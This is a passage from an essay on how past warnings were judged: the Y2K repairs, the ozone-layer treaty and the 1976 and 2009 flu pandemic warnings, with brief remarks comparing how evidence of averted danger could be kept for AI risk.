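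One failure, at a laboratory in the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, did lasting harm. The laboratory used a program to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, which depends partly on the mother's age. From January 2000 the program got the ages wrong, and 158 high-risk women received low-risk results. Chozos, in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, reconstructs the events from the official inquiry. Within about two weeks a nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back. She reported her concerns at least three times in January, once about a woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. A member of the laboratory staff then asked the colleague who had run the Y2K tests, who said everything was fine, and no one pursued the matter further.

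A midwife at a third hospital reported the same concern in April and May. When staff examined the program in late May, they found and fixed the bug within 37 minutes. According to Chozos, two of the women had late abortions and two gave birth to children with Down's syndrome. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* gives the number of births as four. The laboratory dismissed people who had noticed a real failure because it was confident in its Y2K preparations.

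### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin published an article in September 1999 titled "Y2K bug may never bite". In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the spending had been wasted. He accepted that old mainframe programs contained date faults and that a few systems, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, had to work without interruption. For almost everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks. He pointed out that software fails all the time and organisations are used to coping. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers normally provide backups that don't rely on the same software.

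Quiggin also thought that the events of 1999 should have changed people's minds. Y2K failures could appear that year because accounting programs handle future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But Quiggin knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, so he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero too, even if nobody did any more repairs.

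That is too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record was compatible with five or six in 2000. The systems that got through 1999 had also undergone years of repairs. Their success was a reason to slow down late in 1999, but it is weak evidence about whether the earlier repairs had been necessary.

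His main evidence is a comparison with places that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did even less, as did many small firms and schools everywhere. Officials clearly predicted trouble in such places. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. These countries had hardly more trouble than anyone else, and small firms and schools reopened in January with few problems.

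Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. Managers who spent too much on repairs risked little, because a quiet new year would look like success, while those who spent too little could be blamed for any breakdown and, especially in the United States, sued. Quiggin thinks this is why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, whose legal systems make such lawsuits easier.

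### Why the unprepared did so well

Defenders of the repairs reply that unprepared organisations had help. A firm that used a common accounting package could get a repaired version from the supplier without looking for faults itself. Latecomers also had better tools. Thomas says repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies as automatic repair programs improved. Sometimes a warning from elsewhere was enough. On 31 December 1996 the control system of an aluminium plant failed because its programmers had not allowed for a 366th day in a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to switch to manual control.

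Quiggin answers that repairs made elsewhere could hardly have helped if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking. He also asks why Australia didn't save its money and wait, as Italy did. His first point is a good answer to the fears about embedded systems, but it doesn't apply to shared software. Waiting could work for one country but not for all, because somebody had to make the repairs that the others benefited from.

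Another reply is that other countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older mainframes should have suffered more. But Italy did more than he suggests. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 it spent about $97 on Y2K for each telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Because the United States had started years earlier, the gap in total spending was probably wider than in 1999. Even so, Italy spent about half as much per line that year as the United States, so its experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a country that did nothing.

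Many countries also did more at the last minute than outsiders realised. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and the American coordinator, John Koskinen, thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly all the countries attending had begun serious work on their critical systems. Countries that ran out of time set their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

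Finally, there were more failures than the official record suggests. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to an international website even though reliable news services had reported some there. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee's list, which it could not fully verify, includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. France had prepared less than Britain if it followed the pattern Quiggin describes for countries outside the English-speaking world. If the two figures are roughly comparable, preparation prevented a good many faults. They also support Quiggin, because the French economy had no serious disruption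 despite a failure rate three times as high.

Suppose a typical small firm's software has 20 date faults, and suppliers fix 17 of them for all their customers. A firm that ignores Y2K has 3 left. A firm that hires a consultant, who fixes 2 of those, has 1 left. Comparing the two firms measures the 2 faults the consultant fixed, but not the 17 that suppliers fixed at both.

What happened in Italy and at small firms is therefore good evidence about the value of extra local effort once other people had repaired the shared software, and that value seems to have been low. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin recalled that the government organisation on whose board he sat was advised to check even its microwave ovens. But the comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs, because no modern economy was cut off from everyone else's work. Nor does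 it justify the claim that most of the money was wasted, since there is no record of how much was spent on bank mainframes and how much on devices such as microwave ovens. Fixing systems only after they fail works when people notice the failure quickly and can undo the harm. In Sheffield, the repair took 37 minutes, but the fault had gone unrecognised for nearly five months.

### How a success came to look like a hoax

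The story that the bug was a hoax spread within days. On 6 January 2000, the New Zealand columnist Rankin (2000) was already responding in *Rankin On Thursday* to people who said that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money.

The people best placed to answer had run the repairs themselves, so they had an obvious interest in calling them a success. Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, testified a few weeks after the new year that he knew of nobody working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, an official who spent the night of the changeover in Britain's Cabinet Office remembers "a job well done". A sceptic in the same article compares such claims to those of a man who sells tiger repellent in a London suburb and boasts that no customer has been hurt.

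The economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable with the opposite moral in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). A German town fears that the year 1000 will bring rats and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they have wasted their money. An important difference between the two stories is that people had already spotted rats in the basement of the town hall, whereas nobody had ever seen a tiger in the suburb. Programmers had seen the date faults too, but mostly inside companies that kept quiet about them.

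Companies kept quiet partly on legal advice. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalls hearing from finance and telecommunications industry representatives almost as soon as he started. Their companies' lawyers had told them not to exchange Y2K information with competitors, because doing so might break antitrust law or make them liable if the information proved wrong. In October 1998 Congress limited companies' liability for Y2K disclosures made in good faith. This helped, but four months later the Senate committee still complained of "extreme reluctance to disclose" in some key sectors. After the start of 2000, firms had even less reason to publish their faults. Fear of lawsuits had encouraged them to repair as much as possible while disclosing little, so the public paid a large bill with hardly any evidence of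 what the money had bought.

The figures that the government did publish measured progress rather than danger. Richardson (2025) notes in *January 1, 2025* that 21% of the American government's most important systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. But a system could count as ready whether programmers had removed a hundred serious faults from it or found none. Surveys before the new year were more informative, since over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. Koskinen's council cited this figure to explain why the public had heard of so few failures, while Quiggin cited it as proof that it worked to fix systems only after they failed. Nobody could say who was right without knowing how serious the glitches were and what the companies had already repaired.

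The hoax story also had some truth in it. Thomas admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to win business, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. News coverage made matters worse because, as Loeb points out, the end of the world is more exciting to watch than people working hard at computers. Afterwards, nearly everyone compared the quiet new year with the predictions of collapse rather than with the minor disruption that specialists had forecast. In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight*, Loeb (2023) objects to the "condescension of hindsight" in treating Y2K as a mere panic.

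There was also little demand for an inquiry. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison describe Y2K as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before science is certain about it. Companies and governments that routinely opposed such caution on global warming championed it for Y2K. Their agreement helped get the repairs done quickly, but left no powerful group with a reason to ask whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin says the official 17-page account of its programme did not try to weigh costs against benefits.

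### The records that would have settled it

Most of the evidence disappeared when programmers made the repairs. To preserve it, an independent body would have had to choose a random sample of unrepaired systems and set their clocks forward. For each system, it would have recorded whether the date fault caused a failure, how soon anyone would have noticed, how long the repair took, and whether the supplier had already issued a repair. The body could have kept companies' names secret, which would have met much of the lawyers' objection.

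Anyone with such a record could apply the cost-loss rule that forecasters use. Suppose that, of 1,000 sampled systems, 5 would have failed seriously, at a cost of $200,000 each, and 35 would have failed in minor ways, at $1,000 each. The total loss would be $1,035,000, so checking and repairing all 1,000 for $500,000 would clearly be worthwhile. If failures were a tenth as common, the loss would be only $103,500, and repairing systems only after they failed would be cheaper. Estimates of the share of faulty embedded devices differed by far more than a factor of ten, so even a rough count could have changed the decision for whole classes of equipment. Kraft's three faults in 832 controllers were already evidence against the estimate of 2–3% still circulating in early 1999.

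Organisations could also have picked some harmless systems at random, such as fax machines, and repaired them only if they failed. Both sides could have written down in advance what they expected to happen to unprepared countries and firms. The travel warnings came close to such a forecast, and they were wrong. Quiggin and his fellow sceptics had predicted that even countries and firms that did little would come through unharmed, and they deserve more credit for that than they received. After the new year, the same survey in several countries could have replaced the mixture of official denials and newspaper reports. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) asked four independent reviewers to read its final report, but by then it was too late to test the systems unrepaired.

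*Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post on LessWrong, draws on Thomas's account and expresses hope that preventing unaligned AI will go as well as Y2K did. AI developers who want people to believe them afterwards will need better records than the Y2K programmers kept. When testers find that a model will help with an attack, and the company then trains it to refuse, the evidence of the original danger can disappear, as a faulty line of code does when it is repaired. The company can keep the results from before that training and let an outside reviewer check them. It can often publish how many dangerous faults the testers found, and how serious they were, without explaining how to exploit them.

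## The ozone layer

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy part of it. Governments eventually banned the gases, and the worst damage did not happen. Unlike the Y2K programmers, ozone scientists can estimate how much damage the ban prevented, and outsiders can check their methods.

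### From a theory to a treaty

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs must slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

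Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and CFC makers objected that the warning rested on unproven calculations. DuPont, the largest maker, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States still banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Other propellants and pump sprays worked nearly as well, and under the cost-loss rule a cheap precaution can be worthwhile long before the danger is certain. The forecasts also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

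In May 1985, when the official estimate was at its lowest, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over their Halley station was disappearing every spring. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. (A layer of 100 Dobson units would be one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) None of the forecasts had included such a hole. Molina and Rowland were right about which chemicals were responsible, but the known reactions were far too slow to explain the loss.

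Scientists proposed three explanations. Changing winds might be bringing up air that contained little ozone, the solar cycle might be producing nitrogen compounds that destroy it, or chlorine might be reacting in some unknown way. The chemist Susan Solomon suggested that clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere provide surfaces on which CFC products turn into reactive chlorine. According to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, the expeditions she led to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987 settled which explanation was right. A NASA research plane also flew into the hole from Chile in 1987, and on 16 September its instruments measured chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) rising steeply just where ozone fell. Neither of the other explanations predicted this.

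On the same day, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They therefore acted before they had the best evidence on the cause. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments to the protocol replaced the cuts with a ban.

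### A danger that outsiders could check

The British measurements came from an instrument on the ground, and anyone who doubted them could check them against other records. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported unusually low ozone at another Antarctic station. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA scientists went back to the data, they could map a hole larger than Antarctica, so instruments of different designs, run by different countries, had all recorded the low ozone.

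Scientists could also check whether CFCs were the cause. Satellites found both chlorine and hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere. CFCs produce both, while volcanoes supply hardly any fluorine at that height. Some sceptics argued in the early 1990s that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do, but most volcanic chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it reaches the stratosphere.

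The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, Ignorance and the Popular Culture*, asked why the ozone hole caught the attention of a public that knows little science when climate change did not. He argued that people already knew about shields and deadly rays from films and video games, so a hole in the Earth's shield needed little explanation. The ozone hole was also what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", with an immediate risk that affected everyday life, since anyone could picture getting skin cancer from a day at the beach. Climate change had no such familiar image, and a slightly warmer average temperature did not feel like an emergency.

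Ungar's account explains public concern better than it explains the treaty. American consumers gave up spray cans in the 1970s, before there was an ozone hole to picture. Also, only a few companies made CFCs, and replacing them cost much less than replacing fossil fuels. The image of a hole helped make people care about the danger, but it also led many to believe that the hole causes global warming by letting in more heat.

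### The world without the treaty

What happened in countries that did little about Y2K helped to show how much the repairs had achieved elsewhere. CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere, so ozone scientists had no such comparison group and had to simulate one on a computer.

Researchers start with a model of the atmosphere that simulates how air moves, how it absorbs sunlight and how its chemicals react, using reaction speeds that other scientists have measured in laboratories. They feed in the CFC emissions of past decades and check whether the model reproduces the ozone levels that instruments recorded, including the Antarctic hole. If it does, they run it forward twice, once with emissions falling as the treaty requires and once with unrestricted emissions. The difference between the two runs is the estimate of what the treaty prevented.

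The best-known calculation of this kind is by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They assumed that without regulation the production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar ozone holes last all year, and by 2065 the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington burns skin in five minutes.

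In the forecast, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then collapses almost to zero by 2058. Heavy ozone loss changes the atmosphere's circulation so that more air rises over the tropics, and the rising air cools until the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole can start there too. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have missed this collapse, but it is also the part of the forecast that scientists can test least, since nothing like it has happened. In 2012, Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh found a similar collapse with a different model, which gives some reassurance.

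The most doubtful assumption is that people would have let production keep growing 3% a year, which would make it ten times as large after the 78 years from the Montreal Protocol to 2065. World production of the main CFCs had fallen for some years after 1974 before rising again. Without a treaty, governments would surely have done something as the holes spread and sunburn became a daily hazard. The 67% is therefore a sound estimate of what unlimited growth would have done, but it probably overstates what the treaty achieved.

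Estimates for past years depend much less on that assumption. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

To turn lost ozone into illness, researchers first calculate the extra ultraviolet radiation. For the wavelengths that cause sunburn, a common approximation is

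new UV / old UV = (old ozone / new ozone)^1.2

A 17% loss leaves 0.83 of the ozone, which gives (1 / 0.83)^1.2 ≈ 1.25, or about 25% more burning radiation under a clear sky. Researchers then apply the relation between radiation and disease that doctors have observed in places with stronger and weaker sun. In this way the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The total assumes people would have gone on sunbathing as before. Each step adds uncertainty, so the estimates are firmest for ozone, less firm for radiation and least firm for deaths.

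The journal published online the referees' reports on *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, several of them signed, along with Newman's replies, so readers can see how other scientists tested the argument. Even Richard Stolarski, who worked on the paper, told NASA Earth Observatory that the protocol had worked better than he expected.

### Showing that the treaty caused the recovery

A model of the world avoided shows what the treaty should have done, but not whether ozone is recovering because of it. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to that. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, published a bulletin on the previous year's hole, which was among the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) reported that the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990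 to 2010. When the bulletin came out, the next hole was already growing, and it became the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring.

The cause was the weather. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that traps cold air over Antarctica each winter, was unusually large in 2026. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, put the average size of the hole at about 9.6 million square miles. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did at the peak in 2000. That would make the actual hole about 9% to 17% smaller than it could have been. The treaty's benefit is greater than this, because without it the gases would have kept increasing after 2000.

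Both years are easy to misuse as evidence. WMO titled its first account of the 2025 hole *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, but one small hole confirms very little. People who issue warnings will have trouble explaining a bad year if they have treated a good one as proof. The September 2026 bulletin was more careful and stressed that the hole varies from year to year.

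In *Emergence of Healing in the Antarctic Ozone Layer* (2016), Solomon and colleagues reduced the influence of weather by studying the hole in September, when it is forming, instead of October, when it is usually deepest and the weather affects it more. They found that the September hole had shrunk by about 1.5 million square miles since 2000. Using model runs with and without the changes in weather, they attributed more than half of the shrinkage to the decline in chlorine. The October hole of 2015 was nevertheless a record, which their model reproduced once they included particles from Calbuco, a Chilean volcano that had erupted that April. Satellites had observed these particles and the chemistry was already known, so there was good reason to think the eruption was not just an excuse for a bad year.

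The strongest evidence comes from *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a method the physicist Klaus Hasselmann had developed to detect human influence on the climate. Falling CFC levels should restore ozone in particular months and at particular heights, while greenhouse gases and natural variation should leave other patterns. The researchers used simulations to work out each cause's pattern, or fingerprint, and compared these fingerprints with satellite measurements.

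As a simplified example of the comparison, suppose the simulations predict that falling CFC levels will change ozone by +3, +1 and 0 in three combinations of month and height, and that satellites observe +2, +1 and −1. Multiplying each prediction by the matching observation and adding the results gives a score of 6 + 1 + 0 = 7. The researchers then calculate the same score for many simulated periods with only natural variation. If fewer than 5% of those periods score 7 or more, natural variation is an unlikely explanation.

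The real observations passed this test at the 95% level. "The conclusion is, with 95 percent confidence, it is recovering," Solomon told MIT News. Lead author Peidong Wang is more exact in *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, writing that the pattern is mainly due to falling emissions and is unlikely to come from natural variation alone. The satellite data are public, and Wang and colleagues released their processed model results, so a sceptic can repeat the comparison.

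Some questions about the recovery remain. The ozone holes of 2020 to 2023 were exceptionally large and long-lasting. Outside the polar regions, Ball and colleagues reported in 2018 that ozone in the lower stratosphere was still declining, probably because of changes in air circulation. WMO and the UN Environment Programme weigh such disputes in a joint assessment every four years. Hundreds of experts write and review it, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which introduces the latest edition, due in full at the end of 2026. The claim of recovery can be tested because the 2022 edition projected when ozone would return to its 1980 level if countries kept to their policies: by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

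Continued measurement has also exposed weaknesses in the treaty. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, although countries were declaring almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) examined the treaty's exemption for gases that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators had allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these gases would escape.

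This monitoring is at risk even though the ozone layer is recovering. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from WMO that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Two months later, the treaty's members discussed new stations to monitor the gases it controls, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

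### The northern hole that did not form

Ozone scientists have also raised a prominent false alarm. On 3 February 1992, partway through an Arctic research campaign, NASA called a press conference. Its aircraft had found more chlorine monoxide over eastern Canada and northern New England than anyone had ever measured, even in the Antarctic ozone hole. The scientists said that if the northern vortex stayed cold for some weeks, a hole could open over populated areas that spring. "Everybody should be alarmed about this," said NASA's Michael Kurylo.

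Time magazine put the vanishing ozone on its cover. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, the Maine town where President George H. W. Bush had his summer house. Within three days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster end to CFCs, and on 11 February Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. But the Arctic stratosphere had already begun to warm in late January. At the end of April NASA announced that no hole had formed, although some layers of air had lost a substantial share of their ozone.

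Critics, including the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, accused NASA of doing science by press release. The agency had announced its results before the campaign ended and before other scientists had reviewed them, and some critics suspected that it wanted money from Congress. Critics also complained that the news in April got far less attention than the alarm in February.

The complaint about timing has some merit. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and stay there for decades, so nothing Congress did in February could have affected ozone in March. People could have protected their skin that spring, but a warning a few weeks later would have been early enough for that. But the measurements were correct and the forecast was conditional. The Arctic lost ozone on a scale close to an Antarctic hole in the springs of 2011 and 2020, when the vortex did stay cold. In the terms people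 use for tornadoes, 1992 was a close call. NASA's mistake was to let a possibility sound like a forecast, and stating a probability would have helped.

The false alarm did not weaken policy. In November 1992 the treaty's members brought the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to 1996, and they kept to that date after the northern hole failed to appear. The effect on trust is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have surveyed it before and after. The episode gave sceptics a lasting example, but it did limited damage to scientists, who could still point to a real hole every October. In September 1995 sceptics questioned the science at a hearing of a House of Representatives subcommittee, and some members of Congress wanted to delay or repeal the ban, but their bills failed. A few weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul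 Crutzen.

### The claim that it was never a problem

In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter whether people remembered being told for years to panic about the ozone layer before everyone suddenly stopped talking about it, implying that the danger had been invented. Scientists and many others replied that people had stopped talking about it because governments had listened and banned the chemicals that were damaging it.

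That reply is convincing here because there is evidence behind it. Without that evidence, it would be no better than the tiger-repellent defence of Y2K spending. The hole that Farman reported still opens every year. But the level of ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared, according to WMO, and ozone is returning in the months and at the heights where the chemistry predicts it. Some of the coverage in 1992 was overdone, so Walsh could have been right about the panic and still be wrong about the danger.

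### What an AI warner lacks

Someone who warns about AI has no comparable model of the counterfactual. To estimate what a safeguard prevented, they would have to know how many people would have tried to misuse an AI system, how many would have succeeded, and what those people would have done instead. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way every year, but attackers and the companies that try to stop them change their methods. The ozone modellers also had to guess at human behaviour, but they could reduce most of it to one number, the growth of production, which they set at 3% and others could change. They had also tested their model on an ozone hole that already existed, whereas no AI catastrophe has occurred on which to test a forecast.

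AI risk also has no public measurement like the Dobson unit. An ozone reading means the same thing in Antarctica as in Japan, and ozone records go back decades. Test scores for AI models depend on how the tester asks the questions, tests go out of date within a year or two, and a company may be the only one able to examine its strongest model. Researchers could repeat some tests unchanged for years and let outsiders run them, which would at least show whether a dangerous ability was growing. Estimating harm from the results would still require the missing model linking ability to harm.

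## Pandemic warnings in 1976, 2009 and 2020

Health officials who fear a pandemic may have a few weeks and a dozen cases to go on, whereas ozone scientists had years to measure the damage and a well-tested model to show what the treaty prevented. In 1976 American officials warned of a pandemic that never came. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared one that turned out milder than governments had prepared for. In 2020 the warnings came true, but people still disagree about how many lives the response saved.

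### The Fort Dix outbreak

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus from him and three other men as swine flu. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against swine flu.

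Thirteen men had fallen ill with swine flu, and blood tests suggested that many more had caught it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, puts the number at up to 500. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a later defence of the programme by two of the officials in charge, puts it at more than 200. But doctors who looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no sign of it passing between people.

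On 10 March CDC's advisers on vaccination met. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. Nobody equated the virus with that of 1918 either, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, by Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratory at the time. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine. Injecting it could wait, but the decision to make it was urgent, because the manufacturers had just finished the next winter's ordinary flu vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters they needed to produce fertilised eggs for more. Nobody answered when Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of using it.

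CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that described the situation as "go or no go". It gave the government about two weeks to commit both to making the vaccine and to giving it to 213 million people within three months. Only the egg supply justified the two-week deadline. The warning also became more alarming as it reached more senior officials.

| Date | Source | How it described the danger |
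|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CDC's advisers, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic, probably not a severe one |
| 13 March | Sencer's memo | "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | Health secretary's note to the budget director | the virus will kill one million Americans |

Sencer and Millar blame a member of the secretary's staff for bringing up 1918, which they say CDC had deliberately played down. But the second fact listed in the memo was the American death toll of 1918–19. Neustadt and Fineberg could not tell whether the secretary, David Mathews, believed his own figure or wanted to impress the budget office. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

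### A probability that could not fall

By July there had been no second outbreak anywhere, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week. Ford asked his senior health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown, and Ford continued the vaccination program. Cooper's answer was accurate, but as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, officials cannot report a fall in a probability they describe only as "unknown".

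A number could have fallen. Suppose the advisers had said 10% in March, and had judged that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of showing itself somewhere by July. After four quiet months, Bayes' rule would have cut the estimate to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

Vaccination started late, on 1 October, because insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. Officials had discussed this beforehand but had not told the public, partly because they feared it would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

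A real problem followed in November, when doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had had the vaccine. The government halted vaccination on 16 December, by which time more than 40 million people had received it (45 million by Sencer and Millar's count). Early data indicated a risk of about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome, eleven times the risk without the vaccine, and about 1 in 2 million for death from it. At those rates, 45 million vaccinations would lead to about 430 cases and 20 deaths. In the same months, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

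The 1976 warning was a false alarm. Vaccination cannot explain why there was no pandemic, because the virus had stopped spreading months before the first injection and did not take hold in countries that never vaccinated against it. But whether the precautions were reasonable depends on what officials could have known when they chose them. Making the vaccine was reasonable, because it cost little compared with even a mild pandemic and waiting would have left too little time to make it.

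The decision to inject the vaccine is harder to judge. The 1957 flu pandemic killed roughly 1 American in 2,500. A vaccine that prevented 70% of such deaths would save about 1 person in 3,600 if a pandemic came, and it would kill 1 in 2 million whether or not one came. Counting only deaths, vaccinating is therefore better than doing nothing under the cost-loss rule whenever the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.2%. But officials could also have kept the vaccine ready and started at the next outbreak. If waiting would have lost half the benefit, vaccinating immediately was better only if the chance was above about 0.4%. The July estimate of 2% is well above that threshold. A second quiet period as informative as the first would have lowered the estimate to about 0.4%, so by December the case for continuing would have been marginal even without counting the hundreds of people with paralysis.

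These inputs are rough, but they show what officials gave up by refusing to state any. Edwin Kilbourne, the most prominent advocate of vaccinating at once, still defended this decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as the best reading of the science in an unprecedented situation. Sencer and Millar also think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak can be seriously questioned.

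As far as Neustadt and Fineberg could tell, the affair damaged CDC more among journalists, doctors and politicians than among the general public. A television science reporter told them that CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press considered above suspicion. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, tried to repair some of the damage in February 1977, when he had to decide whether to release a combined vaccine against swine flu and another strain. He added outside experts to the usual advisers and opened their meeting to the press and the public. Afterwards he told reporters that anyone who sat through the meeting had heard everything he heard.

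### A secret committee in 2009

In spring 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee of 16 experts. WHO named only the committee's chair, saying that secrecy would protect the other members from outside influence. The declaration activated contracts under which governments had agreed to buy vaccine.

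Most people who caught the 2009 H1N1 virus did not need hospital treatment. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and a study led by CDC researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That is comparable to the toll of seasonal flu, although far more of the dead were under 65. A year after the WHO declared a pandemic, governments were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts, and antiviral drugs worth billions of dollars lay unused in warehouses.

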